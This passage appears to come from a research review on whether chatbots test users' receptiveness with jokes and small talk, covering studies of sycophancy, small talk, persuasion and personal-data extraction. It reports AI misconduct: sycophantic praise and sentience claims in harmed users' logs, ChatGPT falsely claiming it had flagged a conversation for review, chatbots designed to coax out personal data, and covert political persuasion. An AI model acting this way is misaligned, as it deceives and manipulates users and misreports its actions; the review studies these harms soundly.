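The screenshots are weak evidence of who started the behavior they show, though. They average between five and six turns, and the user decided where to crop them, so the first message shown may be a reply to something the chatbot wrote earlier. People also tend to post conversations that are funny or shocking, and the chatbots in the screenshots are now very old.

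### Long conversations that went wrong

Moore and colleagues studied much longer records, containing 391,562 messages. The logs came from nineteen people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots, or from family members acting for them. All the logs showed signs of delusional thinking, such as a belief that the chatbot was conscious or that the user had discovered faster-than-light travel. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o.

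The researchers had a language model label each message for 28 kinds of behavior. In a sample, its labels matched the majority view of human raters 78 percent of the time. It labeled more than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages sycophantic, and in 37.5 percent it found that the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had great significance.

Moore and colleagues describe a common pattern in which the chatbot restated a user's idea, praised it and extended it. One user mentioned that an AI's inability to feel stillness might prevent it from being sentient. The chatbot replied with a compliment, calling this "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy", and an engagement hook, asking whether they should explore it further.

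Users often expressed affection before the chatbot did. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. These figures don't measure how often the chatbot's earlier warmth had encouraged the user to express interest.

After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was also more than twice as long on average as after other messages. After a chatbot claimed to be sentient, it was more than 50 percent longer. The comparison accounted for how far into the conversation each message came. Even so, someone who has fallen in love with a chatbot is likely to keep writing whatever it replies. Moore and colleagues stress that they found only correlations, in a small group of people who had all come to harm.

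*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) uses the same 19 people's logs to estimate how delusional content passed between users and the chatbot. Users had a strong but brief influence on the chatbot, while its influence on them lasted longer. The largest effect was the chatbot's influence on itself, since its messages tended to stay more delusional once they had become so.

This may explain why the screenshots made chatbots look mainly reactive. Over five turns, a user's strong, immediate influence on the chatbot is easier to see than the chatbot's slow influence on the user. The persistence also resembles the laboratory finding that models copy their own earlier lines. If a chatbot's friendliness sustains itself in the same way, its tenth joke may depend more on the previous nine than on anything the user wrote. The chatbot would then be less like a tester, which has to respond to the user's reactions,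 but nobody has done this analysis for jokes.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, who had come to believe over nearly a month that the fate of the world depended on him. When Brooks realized that ChatGPT had misled him, he demanded that it report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it had flagged the conversation for human review, and it repeated this when he questioned it and again hours later (Adler, 2025, *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*). OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't flag conversations for human review.

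Brooks reacted very coldly, and ChatGPT responded by reassuring him and inventing something that might satisfy his request. This is one extreme case, and Brooks was demanding action rather than a change of tone, so it doesn't show how assistants usually respond to a rebuff.

### Why logs can't reveal a motive

A chat log can show users replying warmly more often after a joke than after a plain answer even if the jokes had no effect. Suppose half of 1,000 users are chatty and half are curt. The assistant picks up the tone of each user's first message and jokes with 40 percent of the chatty users and 10 percent of the curt ones. Chatty users reply warmly 60 percent of the time and curt users 10 percent of the time, with or without a joke.

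| | Conversations | Warm replies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a joke | 250 | 125 | 50% |
| After a plain answer | 750 | 225 | 30% |

Warm replies are much more common after jokes, but only because the assistant joked more with users who were already warm. Comparing chatty users only with one another would remove the difference. But a researcher can only sort users by what the log shows, and a short first message may come from a chatty person in a hurry.

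The same problem arises in interpreting what the assistant does next. If it keeps joking with users who reply warmly, it may be using what it learned from the first joke, or it may be responding to friendliness that was there from the start. To tell these apart, a researcher would need to know how the same user would have answered a plain reply and how the assistant would then have continued, neither of which is in the log.

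Chat logs alone can't establish that an assistant is testing how receptive a user is, though they can provide evidence against it. Even a perfect record of cause and effect wouldn't show the motive, since the assistant could still have made the first joke out of habit.

### What developers can see

Developers have much better data than outsiders. In A/B tests, they can separate the effect of a chattier version from how friendly users already were. They also have users' ratings and can see who comes back. If an assistant has memory, they may know what it had saved about a user before it made a joke. Moore and colleagues, by contrast, couldn't determine which model nine of their 19 participants had used.

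A developer could also test how jokes affect users' replies. It could remove the joke from a random half of the answers that contain one, before users see them, and compare what people write next. Because it still has the model, it can generate other answers to the same message and check how often they include a joke. It may also have the model's full written reasoning, though this may not reflect how the model actually produced its answer.

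Developers have tools to search chat logs. Adler reports that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. But when Brooks wrote to the company, its support team explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him, and later suggested clicking thumbs-down on bad answers.

Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymized records of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers. These records would help explain how conversations go wrong. To find out whether assistants test people with small jokes, researchers would also need a random sample of ordinary conversations, since people have no reason to report most of them.

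## How people respond to jokes and small talk during a task

Experimenters can avoid the main weakness of chat logs by randomly choosing who gets a machine that makes small talk. In these experiments, most people answer the machine, and many enjoy it. But some answer because they feel they should, so a friendly reply doesn't always mean the person wants more small talk. Most of the evidence concerns small talk rather than jokes.

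The idea of a machine that chats with people to prepare them for later questions is about 25 years old. *Relational Agents*, by Bickmore and Cassell, described Rea, a life-sized animated estate agent that appeared on a large screen and interviewed people looking for a home. Rea kept a running score of how close its relationship with the user was. Each topic required a minimum score, and small talk raised the score. In a sample dialogue from *Social Dialogue with Embodied Conversational Agents* (Bickmore and Cassell, 2005), Rea complains about the microphone, asks about bedrooms and subway access, remarks that Boston has become expensive, and only then asks what the user can afford. With the closeness requirement lowered, Rea asks about money in its second question.

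Bickmore and Cassell wrote that strangers use small talk to "test the water" before deciding whether to deepen a relationship. The program Rea hardly tested users this way. After many of its small-talk remarks, it ignored the content of the user's reply and moved on after any answer, whether delighted or grudging.

### What small talk adds and what it costs

*See You Later, Alligator* (Pineda, Brown and Huang, 2025) describes a more recent experiment, in which 58 people each built a structure out of plastic pipes with the help of an industrial robot arm that fetched pipes on request. With a random half of them, the arm only confirmed requests, while with the other half it also made small talk, which GPT-4o wrote and adapted to each person's interests. The participants were mostly university students and employees, and their average age was 25.

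People felt much more rapport with the robot arm that made small talk. They also took longer to finish than the other group, but the extra time was idle, and both groups spent about the same amount of time working. One participant thought that talking and working didn't interfere with each other, while another was "really thrown off" when the arm began asking questions. The small talk had no statistically significant effect on boredom or on people's wish to work with the robot again.

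Small talk brought a modest benefit in a test with the public. In *The Wizard of Curiosities*, Vicente, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) added fun facts to an assistant that guided Alexa users through recipes and home repairs. The assistant offered to share one at the end of a step, but never at the start of a conversation or during long steps, when users had enough to listen to. Users accepted 70 percent of the offers, ignored 18 percent (for example by saying "next step") and declined 12 percent.

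Vicente and colleagues compared 1-to-5 ratings from 1,036 conversations. Users who accepted at least one fun fact gave an average rating of 3.94, those who accepted none gave 3.55, and those whose version had no fun facts gave 3.62. The researchers report an improvement of 9.7 percent, but this figure depends on users who chose to hear a fact, and they acknowledge that those users were probably enjoying themselves already. A fairer comparison includes everyone who had the version with fun facts. Their average works out to about 3.83, which is 0.21 points, or 6 percent, higher than the average for the version without them. The published results don't include the spread of the ratings, so it is hard to judge how much of this gain could be chance.

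For the same reason, the 3.55 rating doesn't show that the offer annoyed people who turned it down. They may have been in a hurry or already dissatisfied, and might have given a low rating anyway.

Both experiments compared some small talk with none. In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai (2025) tested how much personality people like in an assistant. They gave 150 American adults up to ten minutes to plan a day trip to New York with one of three versions of GPT-4o. The instructions for each version set five personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, to all low, all medium or all high. Participants then rated the assistant.

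| Average rating | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence (out of 5) | 3.88 | 4.31 | 3.82 |
| Humanlikeness (out of 5) | 2.82 | 3.48 | 3.06 |
| Likeability (out of 5, median) | 4.0 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Enjoyment (out of 7) | 4.93 | 5.67 | 5.43 |
| Intention to use it (out of 7) | 4.31 | 5.26 | 4.58 |
| Trust (out of 7) | 5.30 | 5.79 | 5.52 |

The medium version scored significantly higher than the low version on all six measures, but it scored significantly higher than the high version only on intelligence and likeability. The high and low versions didn't differ significantly on any measure. People called the low version flat, and one compared the high version to "a teenage cheerleader" and found it exhausting.

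This is good evidence that an assistant can be too exuberant for a practical task. It is weaker evidence that a plain assistant would benefit from more friendly remarks, because Rahman and Desai also made the low version less conscientious and less emotionally stable. People may have disliked those changes more than the lack of warmth, and a competent assistant that made no small talk might have done better.

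None of these experiments tested jokes separately, but Bickmore and Cassell cite one that did. In it, Morkes, Kernal and Nass found that people rated computer agents that used humor as more likable, competent and cooperative than agents that didn't. That result is now very old, and it is an average, so a minority may prefer no jokes.

### Different people, remarks and tasks

Testing users makes sense only if they differ in what they like. Bickmore and Cassell report in their later chapter that Rea's small talk made extroverts trust it more but made no significant difference to introverts. For that chapter, 58 people talked with a version of Rea that either made small talk or kept to business, either on the screen or by telephone. Personality affected these results too, with introverts liking and trusting Rea more when it behaved consistently like an introvert, and extroverts when it behaved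 consistently like an extrovert.

Rahman and Desai also measured how closely each user's personality matched the assistant's. A closer match correlated with liking the assistant more (0.30) and trusting it more (0.29). However, most people have fairly moderate personalities, so the medium version matched more of them, and it may have been more popular for other reasons. After Rahman and Desai controlled for which version people had used, the match explained only another 2.5 percent of the variation in trust, which was barely significant, and made no significant difference to ratings of intelligence, enjoyment, likeability or intention to use the assistant.

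If this result holds more generally, developers can get most of the benefit by choosing a good default, and an assistant would gain little from testing each user. But the study had only 50 people per version and could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also measured broad personality traits, and a person's sense of humor may be a better guide to whether they want jokes.

In *Examining Human-Like Behaviors in LLMs*, Kim, Bowler and Gatys asked employees of a US technology company to judge 1,077 replies from four AI models. The employees rated how appropriate each humanlike behavior was from an AI, then how appropriate it would be if a person had written the same reply. They rated relationship-building, including showing curiosity about the user, as less appropriate from an AI than from a person. The gap was largest when a model claimed to have feelings, a body or a human identity, or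 to be the user's friend or partner.

The raters mostly accepted warmth, and 72 percent of their ratings for empathy were the highest possible. One distinguished "I'm here for you", which might encourage dependence, from "I'm here to help". Reactions to compliments varied. "Great tweaks!" seemed fine as a response to a user's changes, but one rater called it manipulative when a model praised a user's comparison as "very apt". These judgments came from a small group reading conversations in which another language model played the user. The conversations included social chats and role-play as well as requests for advice. The 14 behaviors didn't include jokes.

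In *You Might Like It*, Pineda, Mahmood and colleagues (2023) ran an earlier version of the robot experiment in which all 20 participants worked with a chatty arm. An experimenter in another room chose what it said. Several participants found the assembly dull and said the conversation made it more fun, though one felt distracted by the questions. Pineda and colleagues expect small talk to be more disruptive when a task demands concentration, but they didn't test this.

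One experiment with a talking robot arm tested the effect of pressure. Partway through, a loudspeaker told each participant's team to improve its performance. Before this announcement, the 18 people who talked with the arm extended the conversation 27 times per 100 of its small-talk phrases, either by asking it something or by responding to a remark that needed no answer. Afterwards the rate fell to 12 per 100. People would probably have lost some interest anyway as the novelty faded, and there was no comparison group without the announcement. Still, the drop suggests that receptivity can change within minutes for reasons unrelated to the machine's remarks, so an assistant's test of a user could be out of date later the same day.

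### Replying out of politeness

Replying to small talk is a weak sign of interest if nearly everyone does it. In the 2025 robot experiment, all 29 people with the chatty arm replied to it at some point, and together they answered 87 percent of its small-talk questions. In the earlier experiment, 18 of the 20 participants responded to the opening question, "By the way, do you like to travel?" One of those 18 responses was "Why are you talking to me robot?" That participant kept replying, in a tone the researchers describe as annoyed and sarcastic.

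Some people said they replied because they were curious about the robot. One person in the earlier study said, "if something's talking to me, I feel like I typically talk back." In the 2025 experiment, some said they felt obliged to reply. One participant, whose longest exchange with the robot arm lasted nine turns, had wanted to finish the task but couldn't explain why they hadn't just demanded the next pipe.

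People may continue a conversation for reasons other than enjoyment. Nineteen of the 29 participants kept talking to the arm after asking for their last pipe. Some probably enjoyed it, and one said goodbye with "See you later, alligator." But another, who stayed for ten turns, told Pineda and colleagues, "I feel bad stopping it since the task was done."

The arm's design made this worse. It started small talk only after every other request for a pipe, but it also responded whenever the person said something social, and it left the person to end the conversation. More than nine in ten of its small-talk phrases were questions, so a polite answer usually brought another question. It asked the 29 participants 838 questions, about 29 each. One participant complained that "it would just keep shooting questions." An assistant that took politeness as an invitation would also make too much small talk,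 because each remark would bring another polite reply that seemed to invite more.

Answers to personal questions reveal little about whether a user welcomes small talk. Suppose, for illustration, that half of users welcome it and answer 95 percent of such questions, while the other half answer 80 percent out of politeness. An answer then raises the chance that a user welcomes small talk only from 50 to 54 percent. Silence is far more informative, since it lowers the chance to 20 percent, but it is rare. As the earlier joke example showed, a test is also worthless if neither result would change what the assistant does.

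A remark that doesn't call for an answer is a better test of how receptive a user is. In the earlier robot study, people answered 84 percent of the arm's small-talk questions but responded to only 45 percent of its statements. In the later one, the figures were 87 and 62 percent. A joke at the end of a spreadsheet answer is more like a statement, since the user can move on to the next problem without seeming rude. Joking back is therefore better evidence of interest than answering "How was your weekend?"

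However, silence after a joke reveals less, because the user may have liked the joke but had nothing to add. When the arm asked its first question in the earlier study, eight of the 20 participants smiled, which an assistant in a text chat wouldn't see. Seeing facial expressions may not solve the problem. In the 2025 experiment, software detected more happiness in people with the chatty arm but also more contempt, perhaps because it misread their mouth movements as they talked.

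Busy users are also easy to misread. An Alexa user who says "next step" instead of accepting a fun fact may just be busy cooking. After the loudspeaker's criticism, some people in the robot study still answered the arm's question, but only after asking for their pipe. Before the criticism, they had answered the question first.

What people volunteer may be a better sign of receptiveness than whether they reply. The criticism made people less likely to extend the conversation but had no significant effect on how often they answered the robot arm, which is consistent with people answering out of politeness after they lose interest. Asking the robot a question in return is also less common than answering one. In the 2025 experiment, 17 of the 29 people asked at least one question, and the number per person ranged from 0 to 29. Curiosity about a talking robot could explain many of these questions,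 though, and it may not last.

Conversation length is an even weaker guide to what people prefer. In Rahman and Desai's experiment, people averaged 24.6 turns with the low version, 23.2 with the medium and 23.3 with the high. They clearly preferred the medium version, but an assistant could not have learned this from how long they kept talking. The trip had a fixed set of steps, so length might be more informative in open-ended conversations.

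Waiting for the user to start small talk can also fail. None of the 29 people who worked with the businesslike arm made small talk with it, although everyone in the other group chatted when the arm spoke first. If the arm had only waited, the lack of small talk would have looked like a lack of interest. People may be readier to chat with a machine that seems made for conversation. Bickmore and Cassell mention that about a third of people's remarks to a conversational agent from 1999 were social.

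Politeness also varies between cultures. Pineda and colleagues note that people in Germany tend to take "How are you?" literally, and that some Chinese professionals who had moved to Australia were unfamiliar with small talk as a way of getting on with colleagues. A short, factual answer to a friendly question may therefore be a rebuff from one user and a warm reply from another.

### When the machine tries again

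The clearest case of repeated small talk going wrong comes from the earlier robot study. The robot arm asked one participant whether they liked to travel, and the participant answered, "No. Bring me a yellow pipe." When the arm then asked about the coolest place they had ever been, the participant replied, "Shut up!" and soon stopped making small talk with it. The participant later concluded that the robot wasn't going to talk like a human being. The second question was worse than an ordinary failed attempt at small talk because it showed that the arm had not taken the first answer into account.

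Some people respond only after repeated attempts. In the 2025 experiment, six people first replied to the arm's second question, and two others first replied on its sixth and tenth attempts. An assistant that stopped after one failed attempt would have misjudged any of the eight who had merely been surprised or busy. But a late reply may also come from someone who has given in, and the researchers don't report how the two who took longest felt about the earlier attempts.

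Vicente and colleagues never offered another fun fact to someone who had declined or ignored one. They sensibly feared that a second offer would frustrate people, but as a result their data can't show whether it would have. They could have tested this by making a second offer to a random half of these users and comparing the ratings. Without such an experiment, the evidence that repeated bids annoy people consists of a few participants' reactions and complaints like those about ChatGPT's teaser endings.

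An assistant has a good reason to stop joking when a user replies "No". If the user simply ignores a joke, the assistant could wait for a natural pause or for the user to make a joke before trying another. Either approach does little harm, because a user who does want banter misses only a few jokes.

### Letting users choose

A personality setting lets users say what they want, so the assistant has to guess less. ChatGPT already offers a choice of personalities. Rahman and Desai recommend starting with a moderate personality and letting users adjust it, either by choosing a style or by marking a reply as "too extraverted" or "overly agreeable". They also suggest that assistants could learn from users' behavior, as long as users can see and override the changes. In a short article also called *Vibe Check*, Desai and Rahman describe further work on presets that would give designers a limited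 set of styles for different situations.

Settings might also reduce the error caused by politeness. Rahman and Desai cite research in which people were polite to computers, and other research suggesting that even experienced users who deny treating machines as people respond to them socially. Someone who would feel awkward telling a chatbot that its jokes aren't funny may be happy to select "concise" from a menu.

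However, a single setting can't adjust when a user moves from a dull task to an urgent one, and many people may never open the menu. A setting would probably work best as an upper limit on joking. "No jokes" could rule them out entirely, while a user who chose a playful style would still get fewer when a deadline was close.

The assistant also has to follow the setting accurately. Kim and colleagues wrote instructions telling GPT-4.1-mini to stop claiming human qualities or a relationship with the user, but to keep its usual level of empathy. The unwanted behaviors became rarer, but the share of replies showing empathy rose by 8 percentage points. The share showing curiosity about the user, which the instructions were not meant to change, rose by 3.4 points. Instructions refined by an automated method kept empathy near its usual level but reduced curiosity by 7.6 points. A personality setting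 that relies on similar instructions could have such side effects, so developers need to test what each option changes. OpenAI's problem with goblins spread from the Nerdy personality to users who had never selected it, which suggests that developers also need to check the other options.

None of these experiments compared a personality setting with an assistant that tries to work out the user's taste. Researchers could randomly assign people to one or the other for several weeks of ordinary tasks and regularly ask whether they want more jokes, fewer or the same number. Someone other than the assistant should ask, so that people don't soften their answers to be polite.

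## Whether early rapport makes later influence easier

The main worry about probing users with small jokes is that a user who laughs at one may later tell the assistant more, trust it more or adopt its opinions. Playing along might make users easier to influence, or it might only show the assistant which users were already easy to influence. Nearly all the relevant experiments concern the first possibility. In them, friendliness makes people more willing to share personal information and can make false claims more believable, but it does little to make political arguments more persuasive.

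### Small favors and shared confidences

In 1966, the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the experiment that gave the *foot-in-the-door* effect its name. They telephoned housewives in California and asked them a few questions about soap. Three days later they called again and made a much larger request, which was to let five or six men spend two hours listing the products in their cupboards. About 53 percent of these women agreed, compared with 22 percent of women who got only the second call.

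Another group got two calls, but in the first the caller only introduced himself and described the survey. Only 28 percent of these women agreed to the visit. With 36 women in each group, the exact figures are uncertain. Still, doing the caller a favor seems to have mattered more than having spoken to him before, and laughing at an assistant's joke isn't much of a favor. Later reviews of many similar experiments found that the effect was usually much smaller and often didn't appear at all.

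A small commitment can affect what people do when a later request concerns the same cause. In experiments reported in *Walking the walk?* (Costa, Schaffner and Prevost, 2018), canvassers asked some young people to pledge to vote. This raised turnout by 3.5 percentage points in Colorado and 4.5 in Pennsylvania, though the Pennsylvania figure fell to 2.4 after the researchers accounted for which canvasser each person met.

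AI models can use the same technique. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models try to persuade British adults to sign real petitions. They compared eight strategies in an experiment with 9,950 people. One strategy, "commitment escalation", draws on Freedman and Fraser's work. The model first got people to agree on shared values, then to say what they intended to do, and then to make an explicit pledge. This raised the share who signed by 20.6 percentage points compared with a neutral conversation. The increase was 16.2 points when the model gave people facts about the issue, 21.2 when it helped them plan when and how to act, and 23.7 when it could combine all the strategies.

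Asking for small commitments worked somewhat better than giving facts, but no better than helping people make a plan. Each commitment also led directly towards the petition. A user who has joked about a spreadsheet hasn't committed to anything, so these results only weakly support the idea that banter makes users more likely to agree to larger requests.

*Reciprocal disclosure* is closer to small talk. People tend to reveal more about themselves to someone who has just revealed something to them. In 2000, Youngme Moon showed that this can happen even when the other party is a computer. People gave the computer more intimate answers when it first "disclosed" something about itself. For example, before asking about a person's disappointments, it might mention that users rarely made full use of its speed. But the computer's disclosures led straight into its questions, so the experiment didn't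 show that one friendly remark makes someone more open for the rest of a conversation.

### Getting people to reveal more

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested whether a friendly chatbot can extract more personal data than a blunt one. They randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots that followed one of four sets of instructions:

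- The benign chatbot had ordinary instructions and rarely asked for personal information.
- The direct chatbot asked for it openly in every reply.
- The "user-benefits" chatbot helped with the user's request first, then asked.
- The "reciprocal" chatbot also helped and then asked, but it added sympathy, reassurance and short stories about other people's experiences.

The reciprocal chatbot obtained more personal information than the benign one, but the benign chatbot hardly asked for any, so this doesn't show that friendliness worked. The user-benefits chatbot is a better comparison because it was also meant to help before asking but had no instructions to be sympathetic. The reciprocal chatbot obtained significantly less information than the user-benefits chatbot, and less than the direct chatbot, although all three asked about equally often.

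The reciprocal chatbot's advantage was that people didn't seem to mind it. None reported discomfort with it, while users expressed discomfort in 33.6 percent of conversations with the direct chatbot and 19 percent of those with the user-benefits chatbot. One person who talked with the direct chatbot said, "I felt like I was being interrogated." Users trusted the reciprocal chatbot about as much as the benign one and considered its questions about as relevant.

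People also lied less to the reciprocal chatbot than to the direct and user-benefits ones. The researchers checked some users' answers against the details they had given the recruitment company, and confirmed that 40 people had given false information. Of these, 16 talked with the direct chatbot, 17 with the user-benefits chatbot, four with the reciprocal one and three with the benign one.

Whether the reciprocal strategy is the "clear winner", as Zhan and colleagues call it, depends on what the chatbot's operator wants. Suppose a direct chatbot gets ten details from a user, four of them false, and a reciprocal one gets seven, one of them false. Both get six true details, but a larger share of the reciprocal chatbot's details are true, and its user is less likely to be suspicious. The researchers didn't report how many true details each chatbot obtained, so the reciprocal one may have obtained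 more or fewer than the others.

Sympathy can also put users off. A few found the reciprocal chatbot's stories inauthentic or unnecessary, and one told it, "You don't need it. You're just an AI". The models were small or are now old, and newer ones might be better at detecting this reaction and dropping the stories. Such reactive adaptation could make a data-gathering chatbot more effective even if it never used a joke to test anyone.

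These chatbots were friendly and inquisitive at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show whether rapport from one conversation makes people more open in the next. *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (University of Kansas, 2026) describes a survey of 277 voice assistant users that covered longer use. People who found an assistant's voice more humanlike enjoyed using it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk. But people who worry less about security may simply enjoy voice assistants more.

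### Getting people to believe false claims

A chatty manner can make wrong answers more convincing. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people thought they were helping to test a health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a list and got a false answer, written in either a more or a less conversational style. People who got the more conversational version were more likely to find the information credible, even when it was absurd, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

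The researchers also gave some people a button for checking the answer. Nearly half of those who could choose whether to use it clicked it. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and a small warning icon alone did not lower it. Those who chose to check may have been more skeptical to begin with, which may explain some of the difference.

Each person asked only one question, so the chatbot had no time to build rapport before it gave the false answer. The experiment therefore shows that a conversational style can make a claim more credible, but not that earlier friendliness can. The distinction hardly matters for an assistant that is chatty in every reply, because it will also be chatty when it makes a mistake.

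Warmth can also make the mistakes more common. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations so that they sounded warmer but kept the same content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version.

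The original models answered between 4 and 35 percent of questions incorrectly, depending on the test. The warm versions' error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher on medical questions, 8.4 on questions about common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The abstract mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase was 7.4 points.

The gap also depended on what users added to their questions.

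| Addition to the question | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.8 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |
| Admiration or deference | 5.2 |

(The 6.8 comes from a different statistical analysis than the 7.4.)

The extra errors when a user expresses a false belief are a form of sycophancy. The accuracy gap between warm and original models didn't change significantly when users expressed closeness to the model. This result isn't in the table, but it is the most informative one for social bids. A user who accepts a friendly remark is expressing something like closeness, so the result counts against the idea that accepting the remark makes a warm model less accurate. The model's warmth and the user's sadness affected accuracy more.

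The researchers tested other explanations for the errors. Most of the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the training had not made them generally less capable. Two models trained on cold, concise versions of the same replies were about as accurate as before or more accurate. Instructing models to be warm, without retraining them, also increased errors, but by less and not as consistently. These models are now old, and developers who train for warmth and accuracy together may be able to avoid the problem.

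The two findings are worrying together because a warm assistant may be wrong more often, and its manner may make people more likely to believe it. But neither finding depends on the assistant testing the user first. A model that is equally warm with everyone would pose the same risk, and would affect more people than one that is warm only with users who welcome it.

### Changing people's opinions

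To find out whether rapport helps change opinions, researchers need to vary it separately from the argument. The clearest test, described in *Listen for a change*, used human persuaders. Professional canvassers had ten-minute video conversations about unauthorized immigration with 1,485 people in the United States. The researchers randomly decided whether the canvasser would tell a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser would listen closely and without judgment to the other person's views.

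The canvasser's story reduced prejudice and changed people's views on policy, and the effect was still there five weeks later. People thought better of the canvasser when the canvasser listened to them, but the story was just as persuasive without the listening. If rapport made people easier to influence, listening should have made the story more persuasive.

Experiments with AI support the same conclusion. In *Just the facts*, 1,297 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 under one of eight experimental conditions. The model reduced their belief even when it only offered facts and didn't otherwise try to persuade them. When it tried to persuade them without presenting any counterevidence, it had no effect.

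Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared strategies on a much larger scale, with 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points, and one told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. A model told to use "deep canvassing", in which the persuader asks about the other person's views and experiences before making a case, was significantly less persuasive than the model given only the basic instruction.

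This result may reflect a lack of facts rather than a dislike of rapport, since a model that uses its turns to listen has less room for facts, and strategies with more factual claims were generally more persuasive. The result suggests that rapport is a poor substitute for information, while the canvassers' experiment suggests that it adds little even when the argument stays the same.

In motivational interviewing, a related method, the interviewer tries to get people to talk themselves into changing. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that a model using this method had no significant effect on views about immigration, though it did have one on the other topic they tested. They also found no clear evidence that tailoring a message to the reader made it more persuasive than a single generic message.

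A successful probe gives an assistant information about the user that it could use to tailor what it says. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models that had information about people, including their initial opinions and their reasons for them, were only 0.4 points more persuasive on average, and no method of personalizing the conversation added more than 1 point. Knowing that someone likes jokes would probably help even less with an argument about tax or immigration, although the experiments didn't test that.

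*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with champion debaters, professional canvassers and others in 18,978 conversations. The AI was more persuasive than every group. When the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching.

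The limits also made people enjoy the conversation less and feel less understood, so this comparison doesn't completely separate information from rapport. But ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much people had learned fell nearly twice as far. The human persuaders said that in 71 percent of their conversations, they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or attentive listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. But the persuaders chose their own strategies, and some may have turned to stories when facts weren't working.

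Everyone in these experiments was talking to a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, so a persuader the audience already trusts might do better than theirs did. Ten minutes of good listening may be too little to build that trust.

Rapport might also matter more for actions than for opinions. In the petition experiments, the strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures, and the two effects were not significantly correlated. In another experiment in the 2026 study of expert persuaders, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to professional canvassers. People rated the AI as more informative, more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers,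 so either information or rapport could have contributed.

Trust can be a result of persuasion as well as a cause. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. The model was told to argue either for or against the theory, and it substantially changed beliefs in both directions. When it argued for the theory, people rated it as more collaborative and reported more trust in AI. The topics and models were the same in both conditions, so the side the model argued must have affected these ratings. A researcher who found in ordinary chat logs that trusting users were also the most persuaded could easily conclude that the trust came first, even if it didn't.

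### Eight weeks with a familiar chatbot

Most persuasion experiments last a few minutes, which leaves little time for a relationship to form. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot platform and had people use it for everyday tasks for four weeks before trying to persuade them about the policy being studied. During that time, average trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

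They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, people in one of these two groups also had one conversation each, inside a survey, with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

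Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, too little to distinguish from no effect. The one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader measure combining three questions, the covert effect was statistically significant but only about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

The covert arguments about basic income had less effect than the open conversation partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people in the covert group never saw it mentioned. But even among people who received the covert arguments, the researchers estimate that the effect was about a fifth of that of the open conversation. The remarks were short, with a median of 54 words on basic income in conversations where it came up, compared with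 212 words in the open chat.

Familiarity with the platform wasn't enough to make passing remarks persuasive. It also wasn't necessary for a large effect, since the open conversation had one even though it took place in a survey and not on the platform people had been using. The experiment doesn't show whether familiarity helped a little, because everyone had the same four weeks to get used to the platform. The covert effect was somewhat larger among people who had trusted the platform beforehand (0.060 standard deviations, against 0.021 for the others), but that difference could easily be chance.

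Compared with people whose chatbot was ordinary throughout, those whose chatbot argued covertly were also slightly more likely to think that the platform was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to argue more openly or more often to have much effect, which would make the attempt easier to notice.

### Choosing whom to influence

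None of these experiments used people's replies to a joke or friendly remark to choose whom to influence. Researchers assigned people to chatbots, canvassers and arguments at random. This is the right way to measure the effect of rapport, but it can't show whether people who reply playfully are easier to persuade. The nearest evidence is the training experiment in which models learned to exploit certain simulated users, but its developers did not design it to test friendly remarks.

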